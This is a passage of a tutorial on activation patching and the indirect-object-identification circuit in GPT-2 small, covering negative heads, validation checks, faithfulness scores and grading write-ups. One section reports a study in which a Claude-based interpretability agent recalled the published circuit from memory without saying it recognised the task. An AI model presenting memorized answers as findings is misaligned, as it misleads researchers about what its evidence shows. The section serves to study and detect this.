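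Noising from a prompt with the opposite answer always gives a dose of −1, which is twice as far from the clean value as the neutral midpoint is. On the fitted line, L10H7's contribution would change by 1.77 logits under that patch and by 0.89 under a perfectly neutral ablation. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of self-repair for the same head just because they removed it differently. Random resampling makes this problem worse. A replacement from a random IOI prompt with the same two names has the same answer about half the time, so the dose is near 1 on some prompts and near −1 on others.

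### Negative heads

Negative name movers distort the results of both denoising and noising. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a negative head subtracts a third of that if it can attend to the same name in the prompt. The clean logit difference is then 2, and the ABC baseline is 0.

| Patch | Name mover | Negative head | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise the name mover | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |
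| Noise the name mover | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Denoise the negative head | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Noise the negative head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |

Denoising the name mover appears to restore more than the whole behaviour, because the ABC prompt has no "Mary" for the negative head to attend to. Noising the name mover also removes the negative head's effect, so the name mover's contribution of 3 looks like 2. Noising the negative head improves performance, which makes the head look like a fault, although it's a regular part of how the model produces its answer.

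The problem is worse when an experimenter tests a whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half the positive components and none of the negative ones can appear to recover full performance, and they call this an unsolved problem. For example, if a model's positive heads add 6.00 logits and its negative heads subtract 2.45, the total is 3.55. A circuit with no negative heads can match that total with only 59% of the positive contribution. KL divergence would penalise the missing negative heads, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

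Negative heads can also mask each other's effects. In the dose experiment, only L11H10 had a strongly curved response. Ahmad and colleagues found that it receives the name movers' signal largely through L10H7, the other negative name mover. When they moved L10H7 together with the name movers, L11H10's response became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled. Patching these two heads only one at a time therefore gives a poor estimate of their combined effect, so a student also needs a run that patches both.

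## Checking a patching result before accepting it

A heatmap can match the published circuit even if the code is faulty or the prompts are unrepresentative. The checks below catch most of these problems. The expected scores are for denoising with the S2 swap.

| | Check | Expected result | Usual cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patch the corrupted run with its own activations | 0 for every patch | The code reads from one place and writes to another |
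| 2 | Patch the whole clean residual stream into one layer, at all positions | 1 in all 12 layers | The patch skips some positions, or the stored prompts are in a different order |
| 3 | Patch all 144 clean head outputs at END in one run | 1 | The loop skips a head or a layer |
| 4 | Score the two name orders separately | Same heads, same signs | The head works differently in the two orders |
| 5 | Score each template separately | Same signs in nearly all templates | The code looks for S2 or END at a fixed position |
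| 6 | Repeat on new names and sentences | Similar scores for the heads already chosen | Some heads made the list by chance |
| 7 | Use a second corrupted prompt | The changes that the circuit predicts | A bug, or a wrong idea of what the head carries |
| 8 | Use the log probability of each name as a second metric | "Mary" rises when the logit difference rises | The patch only lowers "John" |

### Patches with a known answer

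Patching a run with its own activations replaces every number with itself, so nothing should change. If something does, the code might be reading L9H8 and writing to L9H9. But a patch that never runs also passes this check, so the check isn't enough by itself.

Patching the whole residual stream at one layer tests the patching code. Later layers depend only on the stream, so the patched run must match the clean run and score 1. A score of 0 suggests that the patch isn't running or is copying from the corrupted run. A score near 0.5 suggests that the prompts are out of order. For example, the model might be completing a sentence about Tom and James while the code compares "Mary" with "John".

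Patching all the heads at END tests the head-patching code in the same way. Both prompts end in "to", so the stream at END starts out identical in the two runs. Only attention heads can bring in information from other positions, so once all their outputs are clean, the final stream matches the clean run.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested their code by replacing no heads, which gave the output of the ordinary run, and then every head, which gave the output of the run they had copied from. The differences were below 10⁻¹² in double precision. The code also agreed with a separate single-precision version to within about 0.00001. A score of 0.99 where 1 is expected is therefore too far off to be a rounding error in either precision.

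None of these patches can reveal mislabelled rows in a heatmap. A quick test is to look at the attention pattern of the head labelled L9H9, which should attend mostly to the indirect object.

### Splitting the prompts and adding new ones

The original 15 templates in two name orders give 30 groups of sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a dataset balanced across templates and name orders. Ten prompts per group would give a similarly balanced set of 300. Score sizes will vary between groups, but the score of a head that matters should keep its sign in almost all of them. If the results from one template disagree with the rest, the first thing to check is whether the code found the right tokens in it.

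Paraphrases are a harder test because they change more of the wording. *Beyond Patching* provides 15 paraphrases of each IOI prompt, all with the same answer as the original.

Choosing heads and measuring them on the same prompts exaggerates their scores, because the top of a list of 144 heads includes some that scored high by chance on those prompts. Choosing the heads on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another avoids this. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), which studies the task in six models, tests its findings on 1,026 prompts built from 27 new sentence frames and 40 new names.

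He et al. measured how often testing on small batches of prompts leads researchers to accept false claims. They took claims of the form "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than this often" and set the threshold half a percentage point too high for the claim to be true. Researchers who looked only at the best set on 100 prompts would have accepted such a claim 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts they would still have accepted it 16% of the time.

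Showing that a set of heads is enough also takes much less compute than showing that no smaller set is. In larger models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 patched runs to rule out every head individually, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to rule out every pair. A student who has patched heads one at a time can't conclude that the heads with low scores don't matter in combination.

Patching again with a second corrupted prompt should change the results, but only in the way expected from the circuit. For example, S-inhibition heads should score highly with the S2 swap and near zero with an ABC prompt. If they score near zero with both, something is wrong.

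### Prompts the published rule doesn't cover

The simple rule of dropping the repeated name has no answer when both names are repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tests GPT-2 small on 200 prompts of each of two such kinds:

- **DoubleIO:** an ordinary IOI prompt with "Mary was happy." inserted before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice.
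- **TripleIO:** the same prompt with "Mary sat on a bench." added before the last sentence, so that "Mary" occurs three times.

The table gives the logit differences for the full model, the published circuit and a version of the circuit with extra connections. The ratios to the full model are in brackets.

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 (0.90) | |
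| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 (1.29) | 1.621 (0.77) |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 (2.59) | 0.974 (0.79) |

(The paper's text also gives 2.138 for the model on DoubleIO, but its ratio fits 2.118.)

The model still prefers "Mary", though less strongly with each repetition, while the published circuit hardly gets worse.

The circuit's advantage is an artefact of how researchers test it. They replace everything outside the circuit with averages, and the published circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at S2. The test therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, and the S-inhibition heads receive only the signal about "John". L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

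Adding 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO restored the paths from the extra mentions of "Mary" and brought the circuit's performance below the model's again. All 26 heads stayed the same. The evidence that the model reuses its heads is fairly good, because a new search found no additional name movers and picked out the same S-inhibition heads. The reported overlaps in connections, 92% and 85%, are weaker evidence because the extended circuits consist of the original 110 connections plus 10 or 20 more, and 110/120 is 92% and 110/130 is 85%.

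Name order also has a large effect on DoubleIO. The model's logit difference is 2.83 when the indirect object comes first and 1.20 when the subject does. Nanda's eight ordinary prompts showed the opposite pattern, so neither order is always easier. The study suggests that L2H2, a previous token head, is responsible, because it attends more to whichever name comes first (about 0.57, compared with 0.26 for the other). But this doesn't obviously explain why the logit difference is higher when the indirect object comes first, since a stronger record of "Mary" should make the name's repetition easier to detect and so lower the logit difference.

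### The same task in other models

He and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that could carry the answer in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same layout. They used pairs of prompts, a base and a donor, that differ only at S2. They copied the outputs of a set of heads at END from the donor run into the base run and counted how often the model then preferred the donor's answer. This is denoising with the S2 swap, where the donor is the clean prompt.

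The result is the share of 2,048 pairs on which the patch succeeded, not a recovery score. A patch succeeds only if it moves the logit difference past zero, which takes a recovery of about 0.5. A head with a recovery of 0.4 on every pair would therefore have a success rate of zero.

In GPT-2 small, no single head had a success rate above 0.073, and the best of the 10,296 possible pairs reached only 0.466. The other five models gave quite different results:

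| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | L8H4, L10H10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | L8H0, L10H7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | L8H7, L10H5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | L8H6, L10H0 |
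| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | L8H7, L9H0 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are all published S-inhibition heads. In each of the other models, exactly one pair passes 0.9.

The random seed can't be the whole reason that OpenAI's GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two. Those five differ from each other only in their seeds, but they differ from OpenAI's model in other ways, including how they scale attention. Comparing the five with each other isolates the effect of the seed. They all have similar accuracy and need two heads, but the heads are different in each model.

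A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so L8H6 appearing in both GPT-2 small and seed 343 is a coincidence. The layers are more interesting because every pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 small, those layers contain S-inhibition heads and name movers. The pairs might combine the same two roles, but to confirm that we would need to check where the heads attend and what they write.

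The size of the circuit can depend as much on the cut-off as on the model. Over the second half of training for seed 21, the success rate of the best pair of heads went from 0.958 to 0.937, 0.944, 0.940 and then 0.963. With a cut-off of 0.95, the circuit grows from two heads to three and shrinks back to two, while accuracy stays between 98.5% and 99.2%. Reporting the success rates helps readers avoid mistaking such small changes for a different mechanism.

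The general finding that a few heads at END can carry the answer extends to larger models. In seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, sets of three to seven heads were enough to exceed 0.9.

### Whether the circuit explains the mistakes

The published circuit reproduces nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors when averages replace the other heads. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads at particular positions that would reproduce the missing errors when added to the circuit. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates.

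The larger circuit was then tested on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong. It reproduced 75.1% of those errors, up from 14.2% for the smaller circuit, while agreement on the correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit therefore matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers.

With only two possible answers, any change that favours the subject's name will reproduce some errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the larger circuit with two simpler changes. Adding a constant bias towards the subject, with the same agreement on correct answers as the larger circuit, reproduced 20.4% of the errors. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced between 17% and 41%. The 63 additions reproduced many more errors than either, so they probably include parts the model uses when it makes these mistakes.

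Many of the mistakes depend on the object. When the researchers took the object information from a matching sentence about a snack (for example, "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to"), the circuit returned to the correct answer on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. Much of the object's effect passes through the S-inhibition heads, which then direct the name movers to the wrong person. A smaller number of errors involve five heads in layer 0 that change how easily the name movers find the indirect object.

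The standard exercise would miss the object's role because the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same object. A student who wants to explain an error should also try a corrupted prompt in which only the object differs.

### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Published faithfulness scores, which measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, vary widely for the 26-head IOI circuit:

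| Study | Replacement for the other heads | Meaning of 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Averages over ABC prompts | No preference between the names | 0.87 |
| *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* | Averages | No preference between the names | 0.90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Averages over ABC prompts | Empty circuit | 0.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Values from one ABC prompt | Empty circuit | 0.64 |
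| Zhang and colleagues | Constants trained to preserve the model's output | Empty circuit | 0.91 |

The last three rows use the same heads and the same scale, so the range from 0.64 to 0.96 comes from the replacement values alone. The row with the lowest score also has the best reproduction of errors, 40.6%. But its agreement on correct answers is only 91.2%, so part of the improvement may come from the circuit making more mistakes.

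*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tests several other choices on the IOI circuit:

- Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads gives much higher scores. With the published token positions, the median is well above 100%, although this version is the closest match to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.
- Replacing heads at every position, instead of keeping them at the positions named in the circuit, gives lower scores.
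- Sentences with the subject first score higher than those with the indirect object first.
- Averaging over more ABC prompts raises the score. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template.

The study also shows why there may be no single correct score. It uses a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so researchers know exactly what each part does. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with zeros breaks the program, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

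For IOI, the choice of ablation determines whether the components that predict that a name comes next count as part of the circuit. Zero ablation includes them, while replacing activations with their averages over ABC prompts leaves them out. A faithfulness score of 0.87 therefore means little without a description of the test that produced it.

### Naming the right heads without evidence

A correct list of heads is poor evidence that someone ran the experiment, because the IOI circuit is so widely published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.1 for information about the circuit. Without running anything, it listed the three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads, and described their roles. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

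The recalled list wrongly included L1H4 and L2H2 among the duplicate token heads. L1H4 isn't in the published circuit, and L2H2 is a previous token head. If a student's answer included L1H4 without explaining why, that would be a good reason to ask for the heatmap.

Haklay and colleagues built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that could run patching experiments and inspect attention patterns. It seemed competitive with human experts when they compared its explanations with published ones. They noticed the memory problem only by testing for it directly. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology.

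One experiment tested whether the agent used its evidence by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy hardly changed at moderate noise levels but dropped substantially when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. An agent that relied only on memory would have kept its accuracy, so the evidence must have mattered. The results at lower noise levels are ambiguous, because the agent could have relied on memory or still seen the pattern through the noise.

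An assessor can use a similar test with students. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, changes their numbers but not the model's behaviour. In a reordered copy of GPT-2 small, the head that was L9H9 might be L9H4. A student who patches the copy will find L9H4, while one who relies on the published list will still write L9H9. The assessor could also use the five models with other seeds.

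The published descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in another model, Pythia-160M, that earlier research had called a previous token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Students who discovered this would lose marks if they were graded only on whether they match the literature.

### What a write-up must state

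A reader should be able to repeat the experiment and see how much the result varies. That takes six pieces of information:

1. **The prompt pair:** one full example of each prompt, since labels such as "ABC" mean different things in different studies.
2. **The metric:** which two names it compares, and in which order.
3. **The baselines:** the average clean and corrupted values before scaling.
4. **The direction:** which run the activations come from and which run they go into.
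5. **The spread:** the number of prompts and how the scores vary between them, including by name order and template.
6. **One prediction:** a result the student wrote down before running the experiment, and whether it came true.

Students are most likely to leave out the prediction, which is also the hardest item to add honestly afterwards. He et al. saved their claims about the instruction-tuned models in a file before testing them, along with the number of runs they expected each test to take. They confirmed 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and 89% of the run counts fell within the predicted range. A student needs only a dated sentence, such as "L8H6 will score above 0.1 with the S2 swap and below 0.05 with an ABC prompt."

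Here is an invented write-up with several common faults:

> We patched every attention head in GPT-2 small on the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", using a corrupted version with different names. L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 had the highest recovery scores, up to 0.31. This confirms they are the name movers. The S-inhibition heads scored close to zero, so the model doesn't need them for this task.

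The three heads it names are correct, but the write-up meets none of the six requirements in full:

| Item | Mark | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | Partial | The corrupted sentence is missing. "Different names" could mean an ABC prompt or new names at S1 and IO only. |
| Metric | Missing | The score could come from a logit difference or a probability. |
| Baselines | Missing | A score of 0.31 is 2.2 logits if the baselines are 3.55 and −3.55, but 1.1 if the corrupted baseline is 0. |
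| Direction | Unclear | "Recovery" suggests denoising, which can't show that the model doesn't need a head. |
| Spread | Missing | There is only one sentence, in one name order. |
| Prediction | Missing | "Confirms" suggests that the student already knew the answer. |

The most serious mistake is the conclusion about the S-inhibition heads. If the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary", the published circuit predicts low scores for these heads.

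A better version, also with invented results, needs only a few more sentences:

> We copied each head's output from the clean run ("John and Mary ... John") into the corrupted run ("Alice and Bob ... Carol"). The metric was the logit of the clean prompt's indirect object minus that of its subject. Over 300 prompts, it averaged 3.5 in the clean run and 0.0 in the corrupted run. Patching L9H9 gave a recovery score of 0.31, with averages from 0.22 to 0.39 across the 30 combinations of template and name order. We predicted that the four S-inhibition heads together would score below 0.1 with this corruption and above 0.8 with the S2 swap. They scored 0.03 and 0.93.

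This version would deserve a good mark even if the student's prediction had been wrong, because a reader could see the prediction and repeat the experiment to find out why it failed.
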